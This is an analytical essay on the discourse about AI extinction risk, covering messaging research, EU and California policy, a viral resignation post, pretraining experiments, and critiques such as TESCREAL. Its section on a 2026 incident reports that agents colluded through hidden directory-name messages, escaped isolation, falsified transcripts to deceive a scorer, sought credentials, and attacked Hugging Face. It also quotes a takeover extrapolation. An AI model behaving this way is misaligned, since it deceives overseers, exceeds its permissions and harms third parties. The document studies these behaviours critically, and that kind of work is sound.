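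People can also accept a warning and do nothing about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about existential risk had the least potential to mobilize people in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children did best. Online searches for "AI extinction" had stayed very low even after the 2023 statement. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the weak response to people's reluctance to think about death, poor grasp of exponential growth, and lack of personal experience of such a danger.

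They work for groups that want to mobilize the public, and propose using everyday worries to build demand for policies that would reduce AI risks generally. Consultants at Engagious have since tried a similar approach. Their *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then discussing an attack by OpenAI agents, and only then raising future catastrophe. In that attack, in July 2026, the agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engagious reports that this order of topics worked with conservatives and liberals of both sexes. Its evidence comes from focus groups, which can suggest a promising message but cannot measure its effect on the public. If the approach does work, concern about present harms leads people towards concern about catastrophe,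 so the two need not compete.

### A borrowed sentence in Europe

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the whole extinction statement in her State of the Union address on 13 September 2023. Bareis and colleagues cite the speech as a sign that the catastrophic narrative is "materializing in policy decisions". The quotation shows that the wording reached her, but showing that it changed a decision would require more evidence.

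After quoting the statement, von der Leyen called for quick adoption of the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in April 2021, two years before the statement. Table.Media's *AI* (2023) noted that the Commission, member states and Parliament were still negotiating the Act. Von der Leyen also called for a global framework for AI, as she had three days earlier in her *Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20* (2023). In that earlier speech she observed that even AI's makers were asking for regulation, so the industry's warnings in general may have influenced her. The new measure she announced was to open Europe's supercomputers to AI start-ups, which does not obviously address a danger of extinction.

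Her proposal for an expert panel, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, fits the statement better, although she wanted the panel to study benefits as well as risks. A changed decision is more likely to be found in the final AI Act. That December, negotiators agreed on extra duties for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category the 2021 proposal did not contain. The extinction statement may have contributed to this change, but so may the success of ChatGPT, and an analyst would need the negotiators' papers or testimony to separate their effects.

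Bareis and colleagues also mention that Yoshua Bengio, who signed the statement, became chair of a working group on the European code of practice for general-purpose models. In this case a signatory, and not only a phrase, reached an official body. But Bengio is one of the world's best-known AI researchers and might have got the post without signing it.

### A bill in California

The connection between campaigners and lawmakers is much clearer in California. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, eight months after the extinction statement. The bill's sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the organization that had published the statement. After Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, the fund issued a joint press release with Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing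 Advocates* (2024).

SB 1047 would have made developers of the most advanced models submit safety plans to the state attorney general and keep the ability to shut their models down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Its wording was less dramatic than the statement's. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), gives the bill's aim as preventing "critical harms". These included cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction, according to Gluck's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (2024). Searching for the word "extinction" would therefore be a poor way to find the campaigners' influence on the bill.

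FastDemocracy's legislative record for the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* shows that the Senate passed the bill on 21 May and the Assembly on 28 August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Bareis and colleagues date the veto to August. The error does little harm to their argument, but policy tracing depends on knowing the order of events.

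Many in Silicon Valley had opposed the bill, including OpenAI, whose chief executive had signed the extinction statement. That statement was about priorities, and signing it did not commit him to supporting the bill. In the California Governor's Office's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom also wrote of "addressing the risk of catastrophic harm", but he objected that the bill covered only large, expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. By then both sides were using the language of catastrophe, so the language alone could not determine the outcome.

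A year later, Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Wiener's role in both bills links Newsom's change of decision to the earlier campaign. But Newsom had also convened a group of experts after the veto, so the change cannot be attributed to the campaigners alone.

### The post that 115 million people may have seen

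Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on 8 September 2026. He wrote that people building AI sincerely believe that "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that he also denied that this was a marketing stunt and said that executives toned down their fears for the press. Three Anthropic safety researchers, Evan Hubinger, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, publicly supported his account.

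The post soon had more than 115 million views, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Coxon told Axios that he left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, which makes it harder to argue that he was promoting Anthropic for money. Within about two days, Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence.

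Others had said much the same with far less effect. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's post with two earlier resignation posts. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's, on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, drew about a million in its first 48 hours. X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, so these figures measure exposure and don't show whether readers believed the posts.

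Lichtenberg thinks the public was more willing to listen because it had turned against data centres. Several polling organisations date that shift to February and March 2026, and by September 64 per cent of respondents in one survey thought that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing. Hardly anyone was protesting against data centres when Leike resigned. The shift in opinion may explain much of the American response, but it explains less well why British politicians reacted.

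Lichtenberg also considers an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. A post can start one by chance, whether or not its claim is true. This explanation fits almost any post that spreads widely, which weakens it. An analyst could test it by checking whether Coxon's early reach depended on a few large accounts.

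Recent events are another possible explanation. OpenAI had told journalists the week before that its latest model was artificial general intelligence, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, and Coxon himself cited the Hugging Face attack. But more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter after that attack, asking the American government to support tools for pacing AI development, and the letter drew less attention.

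The wording may have mattered too. Sharma had written that "our wisdom must grow in equal measure to our capacity to affect the world", a line quoted in Futurism's *Doom and Gloom*, while Coxon wrote that AI could kill everyone and gave a date. The effect of wording is the easiest explanation to test, since researchers could show people the three resignation posts under the same name and date and ask which they would share. Until someone does, the data-centre backlash, recent events, the support of colleagues, blunt wording and luck all remain plausible explanations, and several may have contributed together.

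The bluntness also attracted criticism. An article in Fortune (2026) complained that Coxon provided no screenshots, emails or specific examples, and proposed no legislation. However, a Turkish translation of his thread, in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, includes the suggestion that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

It is much harder to show that the post changed public opinion. Americans were already worried in June, when *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll by the campaign group AI Policy Institute, found that 56 per cent of likely voters were more concerned than excited about AI and 86 per cent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Politicians may have seized on Coxon's post because they knew voters would approve.

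The evidence for an effect on policy is also weak. Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, but Lichtenberg does not show that the post prompted it, and the American security measures of June came too early for the post to have caused them. Cruz's remark showed a change in what a senior Republican would say in public, but it would count as a change in policy only if it led him to cast a vote, or support a bill or amendment, that he otherwise would not have.

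### Could the texts cause violence?

Some critics fear that a reader who believes a company is about to kill everyone might regard an attack on it as self-defence. The attack that Transformer linked to "doomer" writings makes this fear more than theoretical.

Evidence on whether these texts lead readers to violence is still weak. A single case can show that an attacker had read such texts and used their arguments, but not that the attacker would have been peaceful without them. A survey wouldn't answer the question either, because it couldn't detect an influence that affects one reader in ten million, even though an influence that rare could matter for a post with 115 million views. Researchers could at least compare what attackers wrote with what lawful campaigners wrote after reading the same texts. They could also test whether particular phrasings make readers more willing to excuse violence.

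### Language models trained on the texts

AI companies train language models on text from the internet, including stories and articles about AI systems that deceive or harm people. If models learn from these texts how an AI is supposed to behave, the warnings could help bring about what they describe. This would be performativity in the narrow sense, and researchers can test the causal chain directly.

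For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained four versions of a small language model from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with fictional villains such as HAL 9000. The other two learned from ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1 per cent of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The scenarios were divided into two sets, and the artificial documents covered situations like those in only one set.

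| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios the documents covered | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The clearest result is that stories about well-behaved AI led models to make better choices, even in scenarios the stories had not covered. The evidence that warnings do harm is weaker. Extra documents about bad behaviour raised the rate of misbehaviour by six points, and not at all in scenarios the documents had not covered. A model choosing at random would score 50 per cent, so the 51 per cent figure looks more like guessing than a learned preference for misbehaviour. Filtering had a larger effect, but it removed nearly all discussion of AI, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of AI risk writing.

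Companies also train models further to make them helpful and safe. After Tice and colleagues did this, the model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. However, they found a lasting increase in misaligned choices when they added such stories only towards the end of the initial training. The benefit of the good examples mostly persisted. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good examples made misaligned choices 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text.

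Many of the good examples describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it, so authors would not necessarily help by avoiding the subject. These results all come from models far smaller than commercial ones, with one training run per version. Multiple-choice answers are also weak evidence of what a model would do as an agent with access to real systems.

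## Discourse analyses that also judge the claims

Some discourse analysts think that anyone who studies how people argue about extinction should judge whether the arguments are good, as well as describe how the texts work. Their reason is that a warning about AI can influence senators and voters, or change what a language model learns, and still be wrong. This approach gives up the symmetry principle's requirement that analysts keep their own verdict out of the explanation.

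Bareis and colleagues give a practical reason for judging the claims. Futures that seem plausible attract political attention, and regulators have to decide which ones deserve it. *Risk Communication in the Public Sphere* also starts from the difficulty that societies must make decisions with incomplete knowledge. It stresses that people should be able to voice doubts and have contrary evidence recognised, and proposes adapting the ideas of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

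### What a listener can object to

Habermas brought his theory of communication together in a two-volume work of 1981, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas (1929—2026)*. The theory builds on a distinction between strategic and communicative action, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* traces to his earlier criticism of government by experts. In strategic action, people pursue their own ends by efficient means, which may include bargaining, pulling rank or hiding an agenda. In communicative action, they try to reach an understanding by giving reasons.

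According to Habermas, anyone who speaks in order to be understood makes three "validity claims" that a listener can challenge: that the facts are as the speaker assumes (truth), that the speaker is sincere (truthfulness), and that the speaker is acting legitimately under the norms that apply (rightness). In his example, a professor asks a student in a seminar for a glass of water. The student can object that the nearest tap is too far away (truth), that the professor only wants to embarrass her (truthfulness), or that students are not the professor's servants (rightness).

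Heath (1998) points out in *What is a Validity Claim?* that Habermas never precisely defined "validity claim" and said only that rightness and sincerity are analogous to truth. The analogy is weakest when a critic wants to judge a whole debate, because whether a sentence is true doesn't depend on who says it, but whether it is sincere does.

### The extinction argument under three tests

Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen (2024) tested what they call the Existential Threat Argument for truth, truthfulness and rightness, and concluded that it fails on all three. The argument holds that people can, and perhaps inevitably will, develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) that surpasses them, and that such a system could cause human extinction if nobody controls it. This definition leaves out other dangers, such as terrorists using AI to design a pathogen.

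They use the philosophy of mind to argue against its truth. They think the argument depends on reductionism, the view that minds are ultimately physical processes, which engineers could then reproduce in other materials. They object that nobody could explain the 2008 financial crisis in terms of particles, and they cite Maxwell Bennett and Peter Hacker, who call it a "mereological fallacy" to credit a brain with seeing or reasoning when only a whole person does these things. They also draw on philosophers such as Martin Heidegger to argue that intelligence belongs to embodied beings who share a social life.

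Even if all this is right, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the extinction argument depends on a machine that outperforms people at planning, persuasion or hacking, whether or not it understands anything. Bankers caused the 2008 crisis without a scientific theory of financial crises, and engineers could build a dangerous system without a sound theory of the mind. Westerstrand and colleagues consider a behavioural definition of intelligence but reject it because its usual examples, such as the thermostat, encourage people to treat things as persons. But a thermostat is harmless because it can do so little, not because it lacks a mind.

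They also begin by calling the possibility of AGI open to debate and end by declaring that the argument lacks truth. An undecided premise is a reason to doubt the conclusion, but not to reject it. They also concede that people could create an existential risk by putting AI in charge of nuclear weapons. The remaining disagreement is then partly about whether to blame the machine or its owners, and a government would want to prevent the outcome either way.

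Westerstrand and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders cannot observe what speakers believe, so they judge truthfulness from indirect signs. Sam Altman warned of existential risk while running a company whose mission is to build AGI. Elon Musk signed the pause letter while apparently investing in an AI company of his own. OpenAI called for regulation in public but lobbied to weaken parts of the European AI Act.

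The lobbying is the best evidence here, because it contrasts what a company did with what it said. But it casts much more doubt on whether OpenAI wanted strict rules than on whether its leaders believe in the danger. A person can sincerely think a technology is dangerous, expect rivals to build it less carefully, and go on building it. These examples also cover only a few prominent people, and they do not fit Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic before his shares vested. Westerstrand and colleagues accept that some proponents are sincere, yet still conclude that "the discourse" lacks truthfulness, even though only its participants can be truthful or untruthful.

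They also suggest that a speech act that fails any one test can be dismissed as strategic. This is too hasty, because a researcher who honestly miscalculates the risk fails the test of truth without manipulating anybody.

Westerstrand and colleagues judge the rightness of the warnings by examining the norms behind them. They find Western liberal ideas of individual rights, along with longtermism, which they trace to utilitarianism. People in poorer countries did not choose these norms, and some, such as the low-paid Kenyan workers who classified data for OpenAI, already bear some of AI's burdens. Westerstrand and colleagues conclude that the argument is legitimate only for someone who accepts both liberal rights and a form of utilitarianism that justifies spending present resources on tiny chances of enormous benefits.

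The Kenyan workers have a grievance against a company that builds AI, but that grievance does not count against a campaigner who wants the company to stop. A warning of extinction also does not require longtermism, since nearly every moral tradition condemns killing everyone now alive. The objection is stronger against people who would sacrifice a great deal today for a tiny reduction in risk, because to justify that they usually need to give great weight to future generations.

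Westerstrand and colleagues treat biased software and disinformation as established harms and analyse only the extinction argument as discourse. Without a justification, this would be ontological gerrymandering. Their justification is that the premise about intelligent machines is unsound, but this is the weakest step in their argument, and much depends on it.

### Eighty-one papers about AI out of control

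Bareis and colleagues assess whether claims are plausible rather than whether they are true. Their review is part of a project at ITAS, a technology assessment institute in Karlsruhe. According to its web page, *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence*, the project set out to evaluate both the arguments and the stories that give them meaning.

On 27 September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two databases of academic publications, for texts that mention AI together with phrases such as "existential risk" or "human extinction", or that refer to "rogue AI". They found 233 records, removed 45 duplicates, and kept 110 of the remaining 188 after reading the abstracts. At least two of the three reviewers then read each of these papers, and they discarded 29 more, which left 81.

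They asked three questions of each paper. How does the author define AI and connect it with existential risk? How does the author deal with timing, probability and plausibility? And which material, economic, institutional and social conditions does the author think such a future would need?

Many authors defined AI by comparing it with people, using the Turing test, games such as chess, or benchmarks. Bareis and colleagues object that success at a game or test is weak evidence of general ability. Many of the papers linked loss of control to consciousness, self-awareness or other inner states, often without explaining how a machine would acquire them. Authors also tended to shift from discussing existing AI to discussing AGI, which they rarely defined well.

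Authors often give numerical forecasts. Alexey Turchin, for example, gave a 5 per cent chance of AGI within a few years, and several papers cited a survey in which experts on average gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2061. Bareis and colleagues argue that such figures give an impression of precision, turn authors into "experts" and imply that somebody must act. Their analysis does not establish how well the forecasters' methods work, which would require comparing forecasts with outcomes.

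They found almost nothing in the papers about social and material conditions. Most papers described AI as an agent that develops by itself and did not discuss chips, investors, ownership or politics. One exception was David Thorstad, who doubted that AI could keep improving itself ever faster, citing falling research productivity and the physical limits on shrinking transistors.

From these findings Bareis and colleagues made a checklist, or heuristic, for examining other texts. It asks whether the author:

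- justifies claims of progress by games and benchmarks, or equates human abilities with those of machines
- relies on consciousness or similar criteria, or switches from AI to AGI
- assumes that capabilities will grow steadily, exponentially or only under certain conditions
- presents catastrophe as something people can calculate, and in what tone
- discusses ownership, infrastructure and regulation
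- has a personal, financial or political interest in drawing attention to AI

Most of these questions apply equally well to an essay that promises abundance or one that predicts AI progress will stall. The answers are reasons to examine an argument more closely, but they cannot by themselves show that a predicted future is implausible. An author may, for example, describe a machine in absurdly human terms and still be right about what it can do.

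The review contains few counts. Bareis and colleagues report what "many" or "almost no" papers do, so readers can't tell whether twenty or sixty of the 81 relied on machine consciousness. Another team could find out by coding the papers in their published *Full list of literature corpus* (2025).

### What the databases left out

Bareis and colleagues excluded forums, books and preprints. They expected the standards of academic databases to ensure careful argument, and noted that indexed publications strongly affect academic careers and funding. Their corpus is therefore a good test of academic quality control, and some of the results reflect poorly on it. For example, one paper suggests creating humanoid robots as "heirs" in case humanity dies out.

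However, the corpus is a poor test of the strongest arguments for AI risk. Bareis and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that publications without peer review dominate the debate. For example, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is a book, and Joseph Carlsmith's detailed report on power-seeking AI circulated as a preprint. If an indexed article defends a claim badly, a stronger defence may exist elsewhere.

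The inclusion rule had a similar effect. A paper had to focus mainly on existential risk, so the review would normally leave out an experiment on whether models follow instructions, even one published in a leading journal. It could therefore miss much of the evidence that would make its subject less speculative. Bareis and colleagues recognise that critical scholars seem to publish outside the two databases, but so do many people who defend the argument.

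These omissions matter because the conclusion goes beyond the 81 papers. Bareis and colleagues call the proclaimed futures speculative "wishful worries", a term for problems that would be nice to have compared with those people actually face, and say that policymakers need not prioritize them. To support that advice, they would have to examine the strongest versions of the argument, wherever they appeared.

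### Can anyone test a catastrophe?

Bareis and colleagues also maintain that people cannot prove or disprove these futures and can only judge how plausible they are. Taken literally, this is too strong. Leonard Dung, whose work is in their corpus, argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest, a prediction that will be disproved if people are still in charge in 2101.

That test comes too late to inform decisions now. Earlier evidence has to come from the smaller claims that make up the forecast, and Bareis and colleagues accept some such evidence when they cite Thorstad on hardware. Researchers also need to agree on what those claims are. *Solving the Right Problem*, a project by Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and Future of Life Institute, aims to collect the proposed routes from AI to catastrophe because the field has no consolidated overview of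 them.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Torben Swoboda and six colleagues, sets out one common account of how AI could lead to existential catastrophe. In this account, developers cannot specify exactly what they want, and whatever goal a system has, it will probably find resources and its own survival useful. The system may improve itself until it far surpasses people. It will then resist attempts to correct it and will use its superior abilities to defeat them.

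The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 provides evidence on some of these steps. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of AI agents hacking exercises from a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", as proof. In an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs, agents could not retrieve the flag through the specified flaw.

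Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated through a shared software repository, mostly by creating directories whose names were messages. Within hours the agents found a way to calculate the flag for any exercise. But in their recorded reasoning, they wrongly assumed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. Many agents worked on ways to fool this scorer, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

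The table compares the five steps with METR's findings.

| Step in the argument | Evidence from METR's investigation | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Developers cannot specify what they want | Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined it | How training produced this behaviour |
| Systems seek resources and survival | Agents sought passwords, internet access and administrator rights, but some sacrificed their own runs | Whether agents with quite different tasks would do the same |
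| AI improves itself far beyond people | None; agents built better tools, not better models | Whether such growth can happen, and how fast |
| AI resists correction | Agents falsified small parts of their transcripts to prepare for deceiving the scorer | Whether they would resist people who tried to shut them down |
| Superior abilities defeat human control | None; these agents were not superintelligent | Whether any safeguards would hold |

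The usual illustration of bad specification is King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. The ExploitGym agents had clear instructions and worked around them, so their behaviour supports the slightly different claim that a system may ignore a rule its developers have stated plainly.

Whether an AI tries to preserve itself may depend on its task and on what other agents stand to gain. Swoboda and colleagues follow the standard argument in expecting an AI to prioritize its own continued operation whatever its purpose. Yet some agents risked failing their own exercises so that others could learn from the result. One reasoned that sacrificing itself was rational because its own prospects were already near zero, even though it still had a large computing budget.

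Of the agents METR had identified as active before the attack, more than 90 per cent took part. But *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the version posted on LessWrong, quotes one that judged the attack malicious and stayed out.

METR's evidence is limited because OpenAI set the period under investigation and could redact non-public information, though METR reports that it lost nothing important to its conclusions except where it notes otherwise. The transcripts were also so long that other AI agents did much of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5 per cent of the attackers, and METR could not rule out that they had misled the investigators.

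The investigation also did not cover whether the agents would have done worse harm in other circumstances, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether it was part of a wider pattern. These questions are untested, but researchers could study them by varying the exercises or comparing versions of a model from different stages of training. They would need more access than METR had, since OpenAI had withdrawn the main model involved even from its own researchers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

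Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, went further in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She compared the incident with the simpler cheating known six months earlier and wrote that it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She thinks that within another six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Researchers can test that ability under controlled conditions, but the "halfway" claim is much harder to test because nobody has measured the distance to a takeover. She is extrapolating when she describes the later steps, in which the hidden agents recruit newer models, gain control of the company and seize power from governments that depend on its systems.

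The incident also supports the advice of Bareis and colleagues to examine infrastructure, because it depended on unsolvable exercises, a repository that did not keep its users apart, and working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Their warning about human comparisons applies to METR's account of agents' "excitement" and to Cotra's "peer altruism". Both terms may suggest feelings the agents do not have. The commands the agents ran and the messages they exchanged are still evidence of what they did.

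### Arguments without their speakers

Swoboda and colleagues examined the critics of AI risk without this social analysis. They took three arguments common in the media, wrote each as numbered premises and a conclusion, and checked whether the premises were true and supported the conclusion. Their paper circulated as a preprint in January 2025 and appeared in the journal Ethics and Information Technology in March 2026.

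According to the distraction argument, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, leads companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that it caused any of these effects. They point out, for instance, that Governor Newsom signed laws on deepfakes in the same month that he vetoed SB 1047. Their doubts are consistent with the experiments in which alarming headlines did not make readers less worried about present harms.

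According to the argument from human frailty, AI can threaten humanity only through human failings such as greed, carelessness or poor regulation, which society already has reason to correct, so there is little need for separate research on superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues reply that society can correct these failings and study superintelligence at the same time, and may have to study the extreme scenarios to learn which failings matter most. They add that the argument is incomplete if some dangers can arise without human failings, but trivially true and no use as guidance if every possible danger counts as a human failing.

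The checkpoints argument is that people will have several chances to stop a dangerous AI. The psychologist Steven Pinker advised, of a doomsday computer, "don't build one", and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt once suggested that people would notice the danger and switch the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence would foresee such attempts and copy itself elsewhere. They think the best chance to stop one comes before anyone builds it, but they doubt that developers would recognise that moment. They also doubt that developers would agree to stop, and no leading laboratory joined the pause proposed in 2023.

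Part of this reply depends on defining superintelligence as a system that is better than people at nearly everything, which makes it easy to conclude that it would outwit them. The definition doesn't establish that anyone will build such a system, or explain how it would get chips and electricity without human help.

The events of July 2026 are a more modest test of Schmidt's idea. On 4 July the agents' heavy use of the repository caused an outage, and OpenAI began a security investigation the next day. On 6 July it switched to a fresh copy of the repository, which erased the agents' messages. It approved new experiments on 7 July, and by the next afternoon agents were communicating again. Hugging Face was more successful when it cut off their access on 13 July. People noticed and intervened, but their first intervention failed even though the agents were hardly trying to hide.

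Swoboda and colleagues say they are not much concerned with "exegetic accuracy" and do not attribute their reconstructed arguments to particular critics. This lets them test the reasoning without arguing about who said what, but it can also change a critic's complaint. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru, for example, is partly asking whether the public should trust people who praise AI's potential and then warn of its dangers. That question largely disappears when Swoboda and colleagues turn her complaint into premises about distraction.

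Their method does not lead readers to ask about the authors either. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter the paper cites. His affiliation does not make the reasoning wrong, but the checklist from Bareis and colleagues would bring it to a reader's attention.

In September 2023 Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, quoted the extinction statement to the United Nations General Assembly and called it an "expert consensus". Westerstrand and colleagues noticed that he had presented several hundred signatures as the agreed view of a profession, on behalf of a government that wanted Britain to become an AI superpower. Someone who studied only the argument could easily miss this, but would ask what evidence the signatories had, whether the dissenters had seen it too, and which side had drawn the better conclusion from it.

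## Whether a claim's social origins count against it

Critics of AI risk writing often treat its origins as a reason to reject it. Some offer a genealogy, which traces a belief through the people and movements that passed it on. Others explain the belief by the interests of those who gain when the public accepts it. Either explanation can be good history or sociology without changing how likely the danger is.

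### The TESCREAL bundle

The best-known genealogy is by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, a philosopher who once belonged to the longtermist movement. Their 2024 paper appeared in the same special issue of First Monday as the Princeton study of the AI safety community. They wanted to know why companies are racing to build AGI. According to the abstract on DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they found the roots of that goal in the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century. TESCREAL is their acronym for seven overlapping movements. Two of them are effective altruism and longtermism, and the others are:

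- Transhumanism, whose supporters want to use technology to enhance and eventually transcend the human body.
- Extropianism, a libertarian form of transhumanism that Max More and others organised in 1988.
- Singularitarianism, the expectation that self-improving AI will cause an abrupt break in history.
- Cosmism, in its modern form a plan to spread through space and re-engineer the universe.
- Rationalism, the community around LessWrong, whose members try to reason better and often conclude that AI matters most.

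In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public conversation between the two, Torres explains that the acronym began as a convenience because the same people kept turning up under several labels. Nick Bostrom, for example, is a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, helped found longtermism, and ran an institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

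*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) explains that Gebru and Torres drew on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting about money and projects, and histories of eugenics. The nonprofit Globaia has listed much of their evidence. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. In 1996 leading figures on the Extropians' mailing list ranked races by intelligence. In 2002 Bostrom included "dysgenic pressures", the worry that less intelligent people have more children, in a list of existential risks, although he expected other developments to make the issue moot. According to Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, the Centre for Effective Altruism tested a system for scoring people that would have deducted points from a candidate with an IQ of 100.

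The scoring system is much stronger evidence than Huxley's career because it is recent and an organisation tried it out. Huxley's career shows that a eugenicist helped pass on the idea, which is little evidence about anyone alive today. But Gebru and Torres also claim that racism, ableism and similar attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that harmful systems result. A set of striking examples cannot establish that these attitudes are widespread. The web text that AI systems learn from is also a more obvious cause of their bias, and it would create the same problem for a company whose founders had never heard of transhumanism.

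An engineer can assess one of their arguments without knowing any of the history. Jaiswal reports their view that nobody can design adequate tests for a system meant to do any task, and that a system without a defined purpose therefore cannot be made safe.

Others have since used the genealogy against AI safety research. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) describes AI ethics researchers who argue that the influence of these ideologies undermines the moral and intellectual legitimacy of alignment work. But Torres divides the movement into accelerationists and "doomers", who want much the same future and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. If the same ideologies produced both Marc Andreessen's confidence and Eliezer Yudkowsky's despair, they can't explain why a person ends up with one and not the other. At most, the genealogy bears on what the two men share,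 such as the assumption that machines far cleverer than people are possible and would change everything.

### Objections to the bundle

Effective altruists often object that people hold some of these beliefs without the others. For example, someone can worry about advanced AI without wanting to leave the human body behind. *Against TESCREALISM*, a combative blog post, gives the example of Brian Tomasik, who works on preventing extreme suffering and opposes both space colonisation and the creation of digital minds. Torres has replied that the label does not cover everyone in the seven groups, and that it excludes effective altruists who care only about global poverty or animal welfare.

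The answer is reasonable, but it weakens the genealogy. If belonging to one of the groups does not make someone a TESCREAList, then an Extropian's email from 1996 is hardly evidence about a safety researcher in 2026. Gebru and Torres would have to show which views each person or organisation holds. In the Truthdig conversation, Torres also called the bundle "kind of a cohesive entity" from the late 1980s to the present. That is a much stronger claim than saying that some influential people belonged to several groups.

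*Against TESCREALISM* accuses Torres of the genetic fallacy, that is, of judging ideas by their origin. It also contains a parody in which somebody lumps democracy together with fascism and communism as "Demotism", because all three appeal to the rule of the people, and then blames democracy for the crimes of the other two. Anyone can discredit any idea this way by grouping it with bad enough ones.

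The parody works better against people who use "TESCREAL" as an insult than against the paper, because Gebru and Torres argue that the old attitudes have survived and cite fairly recent cases. If the Centre for Effective Altruism did score people by IQ, that counts against the centre regardless of what Huxley did in 1957.

Francis Galton, who founded eugenics in the nineteenth century, provides a clearer example of the fallacy. He also developed correlation and regression, which computer scientists now use to test whether software treats racial groups unfairly. Nobody distrusts their results because Galton developed the methods.

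A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum has since written a similar genealogy of the critics. The essay groups left-wing opponents of technology under an even longer acronym and traces their distrust of progress through nineteenth-century Romantic reactionaries to Catholic and royalist Anglican attacks on Calvinism. One reader asked whether it was satire. Another found it fascinating but asked how anyone could check it, and the author promised to cite sources in later instalments. Almost any idea that has been around long enough has some embarrassing ancestors, so even if this history is right, Gebru's point about testing is as strong as before.

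### AI risk as apocalyptic religion

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, proposed a different origin in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He argued that popular writers on robotics and AI, such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, had adopted the structure of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic texts. In both kinds of writing, the present world is badly flawed, a great rupture is coming, and afterwards people will have new, better bodies in a perfected world. Moravec and Kurzweil expected those bodies to be machines or software.

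Geraci was writing mostly about people who looked forward to the rupture, but later authors have extended the comparison to people who dread it. The Social Science Research Council's *The AI Apocalypse* compares fears of superintelligence with Gog and Magog, who arrive before messianic redemption in Jewish thought. The article infers from such similarities that policymakers can give the warnings less weight, and that what is really interesting about the warnings is the age-old fears they reveal.

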